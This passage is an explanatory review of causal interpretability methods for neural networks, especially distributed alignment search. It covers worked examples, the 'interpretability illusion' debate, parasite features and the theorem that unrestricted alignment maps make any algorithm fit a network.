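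This shows where the model combines the two inputs. The transfers from month questions into addition problems, described earlier, show that it adds them as ordinary numbers. The clearest evidence is that the model gave different numbers for the sums 3 and 15 after a transfer, although both correspond to March and would be the same point on a circle of 12.

Even when the model had answered a month question wrong, a transfer from that question to an addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For twenty months after October, the correct sum is 30. The model seems to go wrong when converting a large sum back into a month. Transfers in the other direction, from an addition problem into questions about months, weekdays or hours, gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

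The study also shows how subspaces and neurons can be used together as units of analysis. Feucht and colleagues found the 28 addition neurons by searching layer 18 for those whose output points strongly into the DAS subspace for the result. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%. One pair of neurons tracks whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just those two made the model more likely to be off by one.

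This is the most complete of the three case studies, because separate experiments on subspaces, transfers and neurons support the same algorithm. It covers only one model and only questions that add time, and it doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February. Steering with the repeating patterns in the sum worked only at ten times their natural strength, which suggests they are not the whole mechanism.

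### Competing ways to choose a pronoun

Some behaviour comes from more than one algorithm. In the pronoun task from Trinley and colleagues, a model can look up a person's pronoun, repeat the most recent one or follow a stereotype. People almost never get this task wrong, but earlier research found that adding one sentence about a second person lowers models' accuracy by 34%.

Across the six models searched with Boundless DAS, the best IIA scores for the three mechanisms ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three mechanisms were at layer 8 and scored 0.78, 0.78 and 0.74. The exact sites are uncertain in some of the other models. For OLMo-2-7B, one table in the paper puts the lookup mechanism at layer 14 and another at layer 8.

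Only the subspace for the most recent pronoun was clearly distinct from the others. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, its rotation scored 0.99 on data that isolates this mechanism and 0.00 on data that isolates the stereotype. A separate analysis of attention heads fits this pattern, finding that lookup and stereotype share a route that copies an occupation and its pronoun together, while another route copies recent pronouns only as words.

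Trinley and colleagues then asked how well the mechanisms together predict what a model chooses:

1. For each mechanism, replace the whole residual stream at the chosen layer with its state from a source text.
2. Record the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they".
3. Fit a weighted mixture of the three sets of probabilities to the model's normal behaviour.

The mixture predicted 91 to 99.5% of the models' choices, more than any single mechanism did, which is good evidence that models combine several influences. This result doesn't support the learned subspaces, because the first step swapped whole vectors without rotating them.

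### A failed search for the carry

In its unsuccessful search for the carry, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* studied two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as they wrote out additions step by step. One version comes from an early stage of instruction training and the other from the end of training, after reinforcement learning.

The algorithm is the one taught in school, which adds each column, writes down the last digit and carries the rest. For example, the base could be 2341 + 1232 and the source 5126 + 3217. The ones column gives the digit 3 in both, but only the source carries a 1. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change only the tens digit of the base's answer, from 7 to 8, so the model should write 3583 instead of 3573.

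The study ran Boundless DAS at four layers and two points in the written reasoning. The best site was layer 7 at the point just before the model works on the affected column. The table shows the results on 64 new pairs.

| Measure | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the subspace, out of 4,096 | 2,137 (52%) | 2,102 (51%) |
| Exact predicted answer (IIA) | 1.6% | 12.5% |
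| Affected digit changed as predicted | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The IIA scores correspond to one and eight successes out of 64. The answer should always change here, so a swap with no effect would score 0%. The scores therefore aren't directly comparable with those in MIB. The subspaces were so large that their size was hardly what limited the scores.

Two other interventions also failed. Linear probes on activations at the end of the prompt predicted the carry into a column with 71 to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But moving the activations along a probe's direction had no more effect than moving them along random directions. Copying the complete states of eight tokens at layer 27 never produced the predicted answer.

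These results are evidence against the claim that a subspace at one of the tested sites works as a switch for the carry and can be found with this amount of training. They don't show that the model has no carry. The paper lists other possible explanations, including a carry spread over many tokens or layers, a non-linear code, a poor choice of site, or failed training. The model may also not add in columns, in which case there would be no carry to find. MIB's weak results for two-digit addition leave the same possibility open.

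Written-out reasoning adds a further complication, because the model may already have written "carry over 1" by the time it reaches the tens column. Later layers can still attend to those words, even after an intervention changes the activations at one token in layer 7. The paper's other experiments make this plausible, because blocking attention to statements that apply a carry affected the final version's later predictions more than blocking attention to text that only repeated the problem.

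A failed search is more informative if the same procedure finds a variable that researchers know is present. For example, they could train a small network to add with an explicit carry and check that DAS finds the carry with 1,024 pairs. They could also edit the written "carry over 1" while swapping the activations to test whether the text had been restoring the original carry.

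## When a swap succeeds through an unrelated pathway

A successful search can also be misleading, because DAS can combine two parts of activation space into one direction even when they are unrelated in the network's normal operation.

### How one direction can combine two unrelated ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a layer that has two directions:

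- The horizontal direction is disconnected. Its value differs between two kinds of input, but no later layer responds to it.
- The vertical direction is dormant. Later layers would respond to it, but its value is 0 on every real input.

Suppose the base activations are (−1, 0), the source activations are (1, 0), and we swap along the diagonal between the two axes, which is the direction (0.71, 0.71):

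1. The reading along the diagonal is −0.71 for the base and 0.71 for the source, so they differ by 1.41.
2. Adding 1.41 times the diagonal direction to the base means adding (1, 1).
3. The result is (0, 1).

The base and the source differ only horizontally, but the swap creates a vertical change that later layers respond to. No simpler swap creates a vertical change. Swapping only the horizontal coordinate gives (1, 0), swapping only the vertical one leaves (−1, 0), and swapping the whole vector gives (1, 0). All three leave the vertical value at 0, so the output stays the same.

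DAS is likely to find such a diagonal because its training rewards changes in the output. If the direction makes an angle α with the horizontal axis, the vertical change is 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

Makelov and colleagues also give a small network in which the misleading swap works perfectly. It copies a number *x* to its output using three hidden neurons:

- *h*₁ = *x*
- *h*₂ = 0
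- *h*₃ = *x*
- output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

On the input 1, the neurons are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. If we replace *h*₃ with its value from a run on the input 5, the neurons become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as expected. If we instead swap along the diagonal between *h*₁ and *h*₂, the neurons become (3, 2, 1) and the output is also 5. Both swaps give the expected output for every pair of numbers, so both directions have an IIA of 100%. But if we replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ completely, the neurons become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

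### Evidence from GPT-2

The MLPs in a transformer have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, but the matrix that turns their activations into an update for the residual stream has only 768 outputs. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the activations along these dimensions has no effect on the update.

Makelov and colleagues looked for misleading directions in indirect object identification, the name-completion task in MIB. The four attention heads that signal the repeated name's position are in layers 7 and 8, and heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes very little.

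The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this position in the hidden layer of that MLP, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They then split each direction into a part that can affect later computation and a part that can't. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so for that split they considered only effects on the three main heads that pick the name.

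The table shows results for sentences with new names and wording. "Gap closed" is the percentage by which the swap reduces the difference between the model's scores for the two names. When it is above 100%, the model scores the wrong name higher on average. The last column shows how often the swap changes the model's answer to the wrong name.

| Part swapped | Gap closed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
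| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Usable part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Ignored part of the MLP direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Usable part of the residual direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Ignored part of the residual direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

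Swapping along the MLP direction closes almost half of the gap, but swapping the MLP's whole hidden layer widens it slightly. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the ignored part is removed from it, even though that part has no effect by itself. The two-axis example has the same pattern.

The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect when its ignored part is removed. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-picking heads are most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to send the position signal are the only ones whose output along this direction depends on the order of the names.

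A larger subspace doesn't solve the problem. Swapping a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP closed 62% of the gap. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its 100 directions into usable and ignored parts and swapped all 200 resulting dimensions. The 200-dimensional subspace contains the original one, but swapping it closed only 17% of the gap. The same procedure in the residual stream barely changed the result.

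Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on an MLP with random weights, and added to the real MLP's output only the change that the swap caused. The direction they found closed even more of the gap than the one in the trained MLP. This seems to depend on the MLP's position between heads that send a signal through the residual stream and heads that use it. The signal reaches the MLP's hidden layer, so activations there differ between inputs, and the output matrix can push the residual stream in almost any direction. The researchers therefore expect to find misleading directions in most MLPs between two such components.

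A second experiment used 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. For each pair, DAS looked for a direction that, when swapped, would change the model's answer, for example making it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These swaps often worked, but swapping the whole MLP hidden layer, or only the usable part of the direction, had almost no effect.

This result helps explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the output matrix of one MLP, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits are close to an intervention on a single direction of the hidden layer. That intervention loses almost all of its effect without the part of that direction that the output matrix ignores. This may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model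 stores a fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They mainly argue that real inputs make activations vary in many directions, including ones that later layers ignore. A faithful representation of a variable will therefore usually overlap with the null space, and this overlap alone is no reason to reject the representation.

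Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the three-neuron network, where *h*₃ is clearly the neuron that carries the input to the output. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of *h*₃'s direction along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they use this shorter vector to swap from input 5 into input 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.8. This is only 20% of the full effect, so *h*₃ seems to fail the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect illusions.

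However, this calculation doesn't rescale the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, which a swap along a direction requires. Its length is about 0.45. After rescaling, the swap sets the neurons to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so it keeps the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss.

The corrected example doesn't support Makelov and colleagues either. The usable part of the misleading diagonal also points along (0, 2, 1), so it passes the test too after rescaling. The network is too small for this test to separate good directions from bad ones. The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the usable part can lie anywhere in a 768-dimensional space.

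The general argument about the null space still holds. The diagonal in the two-axis example is suspicious because its usable half never changes on real inputs. A direction whose usable half changes with the variable could be faithful even if it also has a large ignored half.

Wu and colleagues also point out that we can describe the small network in more than one way. Since *x* − *x* + *x* = *x*, we can view it as containing several copies of the input, some of which cancel out. Makelov and colleagues similarly note that after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the diagonal plays exactly the role *h*₃ had before. But they argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP with the residual stream, even though MLPs and attention heads seem to do different jobs. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a model's components are natural boundaries for an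 explanation.

Makelov and colleagues can't rule out that the MLP in layer 8 contains two subspaces that carry the position and cancel each other out, but they consider it unlikely because the same would have to be true of every MLP in a similar place. The random-weights experiment is the best evidence for their view. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about picking names, so a successful swap in it can't show that the trained MLP helps with the task.

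The two groups also disagree about whether the MLP result counts as a success for DAS. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They add that the gap measure can exaggerate a swap's effect. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of one of two names from 50.5% to 50.25% closes about half of the gap without changing the answer.

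The model's average score gap corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of its original answer. Closing 46.7% of that gap would still leave odds of about 6 to 1, so the swap would not usually change the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several heads together send the signal. So a researcher would probably have rejected the MLP direction based on IIA, but might have accepted it based on a graded measure.

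The criticism of the facts experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, and the implied algorithm just returns the source's answer. Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design. The results still show that a direction can control an answer when the whole hidden layer can't, but they don't show that DAS goes wrong when researchers train it on many pairs and test it on new ones.

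The groups agree on where the position signal is in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues found a direction with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, about 48% in that layer's attention output, and about 0% in its MLP output.

### Activations outside their natural range

No real input produces the point (0, 1) in the two-axis example. Satchel Grant and colleagues study this problem more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They call activations divergent if an intervention pushes them outside the range that the network naturally produces for the intended kind of input.

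Even a simple swap can push activations outside their natural range. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with a radius of 1, the source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Some swap will leave the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

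They also measured divergence in three common kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

Divergence can be harmless. A change inside the null space of the next weight matrix doesn't affect that matrix's output. Divergence is also harmless when a variable affects behaviour only through its sign and the swap keeps that sign. Suppose the variable is usually about 2 for small objects and about 5 for large ones. A swap could combine a value of 2 with a large object, which never happens naturally, but the output would be the same because both values are positive.

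Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. A change in the null space doesn't affect claims about what a whole layer outputs, but it could affect claims about what individual neurons contribute.

To show a harmful case, Grant and colleagues construct a network in which four inputs feed a layer of three ReLU units. The network outputs "class A" if the units' activations sum to a positive number. The first or second unit is active on natural class-A inputs, and no unit is active on class-B inputs. The third unit computes ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄), which is 0 on all natural inputs.

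The average difference between the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class-B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units remain at 0, but the third is now 0.5, so the network answers "class A". This is the answer a researcher would have predicted, but it came from a unit that plays no part in how the network normally recognises class A.

Such an intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same altered activations lead to "class A" in one context, but to a third answer, "class C", when a separate context signal is 0.9. On natural inputs, a signal of that strength never causes "class C". An experiment that covered only the first context would miss this side effect.

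As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. For each swap, they take natural activations from inputs where the variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and average them. If *h*′ is the activation vector after the swap and *h*\* is this average, the new loss is

DAS loss + ε × (½ × squared distance between *h*′ and *h*\* − ½ × cosine similarity of *h*′ and *h*\*)

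The number ε sets how much closeness matters. In the two-axis example, *h*\* would be (1, 0) and *h*′ would be (0, 1), so the extra term would penalise the diagonal.

The researchers tried this on the price-range task in Alpaca. For small values of ε, divergence fell and IIA stayed the same. They also tested a modified version, without the DAS loss, on a small network with ten classes. This version reduced their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% with either loss. Alignments trained with the modified loss also worked better on classes from a different part of the task. Divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in how well alignments transferred.

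This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Grant and colleagues say that smaller divergences can still activate hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. The method also needs labelled natural examples of each combination of values.

### Parasite features

A swap may mislead even if it uses only directions that are active on natural inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a more general version of the problem, which also involves two directions:

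- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman.
- A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way, such as from a singular verb to a plural one.

A parasite feature arises when an alignment map links a discriminative direction to a steering direction that the model uses independently. Unlike the disconnected direction in the earlier example, the discriminative direction can affect other parts of the model. The steering direction can also be active on natural inputs, so the model may sometimes produce the altered activations, though not for the input in question.

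Sutter and colleagues start by imagining an extra neuron in a language model that handles English verbs correctly. The neuron's activation is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. Yet swapping the subject's gender along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction for verb number could change the verb from "is" to "are".

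They prove that an invertible linear map can create this kind of link under three conditions:

1. There is a steering direction. Pushing the activations past a threshold on one side produces one kind of output, and pushing them past the opposite threshold produces the other kind.
2. There is a discriminative direction, along which the two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of a gap.
3. The groups are far enough apart, and each is compact enough, for a single scaling factor to work for every swap. Swaps between groups must cross the steering threshold, and swaps within a group must not.

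For example, suppose the two directions are perpendicular. The two groups are at least 2 apart along the discriminative direction, and members of the same group differ by at most 0.3. Along the steering direction, natural activations lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the thresholds are at −2 and 2. Suppose also that the map moves activations two units along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative direction. A swap between groups then moves them by at least 4, which is always enough to cross a threshold, while a swap within a group moves them by at most 0.6, which is never enough. Any factor between 1.25 and 5 would work.

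Under the theorem's conditions, an algorithm that links the property to the output counts as an abstraction of the network, even if the network never links them. Researchers already knew that arbitrary non-linear maps can match almost any algorithm to almost any network, but this theorem needs only a linear map. The proof also assumes that the network's outputs match the algorithm's when nobody intervenes. This assumption is necessary because swapping an input's activations into the same input changes nothing.

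The paper's separate theorem for rotations, the maps used in the original DAS, has stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify a difference, and a swap along the diagonal passes on only half of it. In the example above, groups that are 2 apart would produce a movement of about 1, which is too small. Each group would have to be more than 2.5 from the midpoint between them, instead of 1. The theorem also limits how much members of a group may vary along both directions. Rotations are therefore less likely to produce parasite features, but they still can.

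### A nonsense rule and a plausible one

Sutter and colleagues' main experiments used maps slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the activations and then apply an invertible linear map that can stretch and skew the plane of the first two coordinates. The researchers then swapped one of those two coordinates.

Their first task uses a nonsense rule in which the verb should be singular if the subject is a man and plural if it is a woman. "The man next to the counter" should be followed by "is", and "The woman next to the counter" by "are". A competent model doesn't follow this rule. The researchers trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences in Pythia-1B, a small language model, and tested them on 50 new pairs. Swapping the learned coordinate strongly affected the verb in many layers, and the flexible maps worked better than rotations.

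The experiment doesn't exactly fit the theorem, because Pythia-1B normally prefers a singular verb after "the woman" and so breaks the rule without any intervention. To account for this, the researchers trained swaps between subjects of the same gender to have no effect. The experiment still shows that a learned map can use gender to control the verb when the model itself doesn't.

Results in two other models suggest that ordinary rotations can have the same problem. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 17 on average, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12. Sutter and colleagues don't settle whether the rotations found parasite features in these models, but no faithful feature should make gender control whether an English verb is singular or plural.

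Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule as an account of a language model. The carry in two-digit addition is more worrying because researchers do look for variables like it. If a swap removes the carry from 27 + 64 = 91, the model should answer 81.

Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99% of these problems, but in the MIB benchmark, rotations had failed to find a representation of the carry. The more flexible maps found a plane at layer 20 where swaps reliably had the predicted effect. Someone who saw only this success rate might conclude that the model had represented the carry there and that rotations were too limited to isolate it.

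Three further tests point to a parasite feature. In the first, the researchers removed the plane from the residual stream. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model can therefore add almost as well without the plane. This test isn't conclusive on its own, because later components sometimes compensate for missing information.

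The researchers then mapped the plane by moving the activations for random test problems to points all over it and recording how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving the activations along the other changed the answer by +10 or −10. The natural activations all lay in a region in between, where the answer didn't change. The map for the gender rule looked similar.

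A comparison experiment applied the same procedure to real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Sentences already lay in the region for the verb form that matched their subject, singular or plural. The same direction could both separate the inputs and change the output.

In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the carry rule with absurd ones, training maps to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 3, so a high score for a carry that adds 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses one. The model may still have a real carry, perhaps in a non-linear form, but these maps didn't show it.

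In an experiment on sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to use the sentence's topic (entertainment or food) to control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. Swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the target answer by about 37 on average. But swaps within a topic also changed the odds noticeably, so the map didn't fully isolate the topic.

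Identifying a parasite feature is also partly a matter of judgement. The definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, which Sutter and colleagues say is hard to define in a deep network. They suggest two signs of independence: the properties are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect where the other changes the output. Gender and verb number in English clearly show the first sign, but a carry and a change of 10 in the answer do not, so that case needed extra tests.

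### Checking a successful swap

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because every component's contribution at a token has to pass through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and looks for subspaces that share little information, so that swapping one is less likely to create an unnatural combination. However, the parasite features for gender and the carry were both in the residual stream, so searching there is not enough to avoid such features.

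The comparison with whole-vector swaps that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend also helps here. If swapping along a direction changes the answer but swapping the whole vector doesn't, as in GPT-2's MLP, the direction is probably misleading. A direction that merely has a larger effect than the whole vector is less suspicious, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated did too. It also makes sense to swap along the discriminative direction alone, which should change the output if later layers use that direction for the variable.

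Tracing the direction's connections takes more work. In GPT-2, the case for the residual direction became much stronger once the researchers showed which heads write to it and which respond to it.

Grant and colleagues suggest reporting how far interventions push activations from their natural range, moving them back into that range to see whether the effect remains, and checking for ReLU units that become active only after the intervention. They also recommend repeating the intervention in other contexts. The size of the change is not a reliable warning sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a swap along a single direction can activate an unrelated pathway even though it never moves the activations further than the natural difference between source and base.

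Removing the learned subspace and mapping its geometry, as Sutter and colleagues did, can show whether the model depends on that subspace and whether natural inputs already lie where they should under the algorithm. The removal test needs a control that removes random subspaces of the same size.

I would add a nonsense rule to any study that uses a map more flexible than a rotation. Researchers can keep the same inputs, layer and amount of training, and change only what the variable is supposed to do. If the nonsense rule scores as well as the real one, the score isn't evidence for the real one. Makelov and colleagues' experiment with random weights applies the same idea to the network instead of the algorithm.

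The accuracy of each check is less clear, because in most models nobody knows which successful swaps are misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds cases where this is known and scores detection methods against them.

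## How flexible the alignment map may be

DAS searches only for rotations, but the definition of abstraction-under-translation leaves the choice of map open. A more flexible map can find variables that a rotation misses, such as the onion codes in small recurrent networks. It can also compute part of the algorithm itself, so that swaps succeed even when the network doesn't follow the algorithm. One way to check for this is to try the map on a network that hasn't learned anything.

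### Untrained networks as a control

Geiger and colleagues included such a control in the original DAS paper. They built networks for the hierarchical equality task, left the weights at their random starting values, and trained only the rotation. Each input had 16 numbers, four for each of four objects. Without intervention, the networks were right half the time, which is chance.

In small networks, training the rotation didn't raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above chance. IIA rose only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. The researchers had expected this, because more neurons give DAS more random structure to search. Each random neuron computes a random function of the input. With thousands of neurons, some of these functions will happen to be related to whether two objects match, and a rotation can combine them into a direction that is more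 strongly related.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. This is true of the small networks, but in the large ones, which have more random structure, DAS can partly do so. The control therefore needs to be about as large as the network under study. For rotations, the evidence at a realistic size is fairly reassuring, because on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, Boundless DAS barely beat always giving the most common answer.

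### A theorem about unrestricted maps

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
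2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activations would make the network give that answer.
4. The network is big enough. It has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, even though functions like ReLU discard information. Two inputs could share activations only if some weight had one exact value, and the chance of drawing an exact value from a continuous range is zero. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

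The third assumption can fail in principle because a language model with a very large vocabulary may be unable to output some tokens. Earlier research suggests this is rare in practice.

The theorem covers swaps that insert values from real inputs, which are the swaps researchers use. Under the right map, IIA would be 100% for each of these algorithms.

### How the proof works

The two-neuron network with the 20-degree tilt is small enough to show the idea. It takes two bits and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its output is *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8, and a positive output means "true". We can build a map for it like this:

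1. Number the inputs: (0, 0) is 1, (0, 1) is 2, (1, 0) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4.
2. Let the map turn the activations for input 1 into (1, 1), those for input 2 into (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input by itself.
3. Assign the first coordinate to the algorithm's variable and leave the second one as a spare. With input 2 as the base and input 3 as the source, a swap gives (3, 2), which no input produces.
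4. Work out the algorithm's answer for this swap. The variable has its value from input 3, and everything else comes from input 2.
5. Let the inverse of the map turn (3, 2) into any unused activations that make the network give this answer.

Two different algorithms correctly compute whether two bits are both 1 on all four possible inputs. The copying algorithm stores the first bit, then checks whether it and the second bit are both 1. The matching algorithm stores whether the two bits match, then answers "true" if they do and the second bit is 1.

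The two algorithms predict different outputs for the swap in step 3. The copying algorithm takes a 1 from the source (1, 0), and the second bit of the base (0, 1) is also 1, so it predicts "true". The matching algorithm takes "the bits differ" from the source, so it predicts "false". For the copying algorithm, we can send (3, 2) back to the activations (7, 1), where the output is 6.2. For the matching algorithm, we can send it to (−7, 1), where the output is −7.8.

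There are 12 pairs of different inputs, and each pair gives its own mixed point, so we can choose all 12 answers freely. Both algorithms then reach an IIA of 100%. We learn nothing from these successes about the steps the network takes, because we used the algorithm's answers to build the map.

The general proof must show that the unused activations never run out. If the inputs are countable, so are the mixed points. A small enough change in the activations doesn't change a clear answer, so each answer has a whole region of activation space, which is uncountable and therefore always contains unused points. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and carries the values of earlier variables in the spare coordinates. Computers store activations with limited precision, so the argument about infinite sets doesn't apply to them exactly. I doubt this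 matters much in practice, since even a small layer has far more possible states than anyone could test.

A linear map can't produce a perfect score for the matching algorithm in this network. With the base (1, 1), the output is 0.08. The bits differ in both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so swapping from either one should make the answer "false", which means lowering the output by at least 0.08. With a linear map, the effect of swapping from (0, 0) is the sum of those two effects, because the rest of this network is linear up to its threshold. The output must therefore fall by at least 0.16, which makes the answer "false". But the bits of (0, 0) match, so the algorithm predicts "true". The test can reject the algorithm here because the map is restricted to be linear.

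### Learning flexible maps in practice

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might never find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible network, a neural network that can be run backwards exactly. Each of its layers splits the activations into two halves, *a* and *b*, and updates them in turn:

new *a* = *a* + *F*(*b*)

new *b* = *b* + *G*(new *a*)

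*F* and *G* can be any small neural networks. To undo the layer, we subtract *G*(new *a*) from the new *b* to recover *b*, then subtract *F*(*b*) from the new *a* to recover *a*. Adding layers makes the map more flexible while keeping it invertible.

They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment on trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons. The scores for "both checks" and "left check" fell in the deeper layers when they used rotations, as in the original study, but were nearly perfect at every layer when they used a ten-layer reversible map. The deeper layers still distinguish between different inputs, so a flexible map may be able to compute the checks itself.

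More worryingly, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% for "both checks" (chance is 50%) on untrained networks of the same size. Simpler maps scored well only after the network had trained for a while.

No map worked well for one algorithm, "first object". Its score stayed near 50% even with the reversible network, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues measured the score on the training examples themselves. It was at most 55% with 1.28 million examples but above 99% with only 1,000. The reversible network could memorise that many swaps but wasn't flexible enough to fit the larger set.

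The activations suggest why this was so hard. Among inputs with the same results for both equality checks, the closest pairs in the first layer were only about 0.0006 apart, compared with 0.011 for inputs whose results differed. The network still encoded the identity of the objects, but only in tiny differences between activations. The original DAS study concluded that its equality networks discard the objects, but this experiment suggests that a faint trace of them remains.

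### Random language models that seem to follow an algorithm

Sutter and colleagues then studied indirect object identification, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the model should predict "Juana" rather than "Kristi". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. If a swap changes this variable from "second" to "first", the giver becomes Juana and the answer should change to "Kristi".

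Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with a reversible map at the middle layer, Sutter and colleagues got near-perfect IIA for randomly initialized models of every size. The two smallest models scored lower fully trained than they did with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract. We would want a measure of what a model has learned to score the trained versions higher.

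They also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000.

- An eight-layer reversible map gave a near-perfect IIA at every point, including before training.
- A four-layer map did almost as well, with a dip at step 1,000.
- One- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only as training went on.
- Linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy, and came close to a perfect score only at the end.

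This is good evidence that linear maps measure something about the model's skill. Sutter and colleagues say it inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

The experiments with models that can't do the task go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. If a network gives wrong answers when nobody intervenes, no map can make a correct algorithm an abstraction of it. Its IIA can still be high, because swaps between different inputs don't test the network's ordinary answers. In the two-bit example, we could choose the answers for the 12 mixed points but not for the four points that come from real inputs.

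The experiments on untrained models show that near-perfect IIA doesn't guarantee abstraction. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA easily fixes this. The theorem raises a separate problem that better measurement can't fix, because it shows that even perfect abstraction means little if the map is unrestricted.

Sutter and colleagues describe a "non-linear representation dilemma." Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in other ways, but if they allow any map, every algorithm for the task passes the test. There is no agreement on how much flexibility to allow between these extremes.

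### Rocks, walls and finite-state machines

Philosophers had a similar debate about computation decades earlier. According to a simple theory, a physical system implements a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's states so that the physical states occur in the order the computation specifies. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this theory makes implementation trivial.

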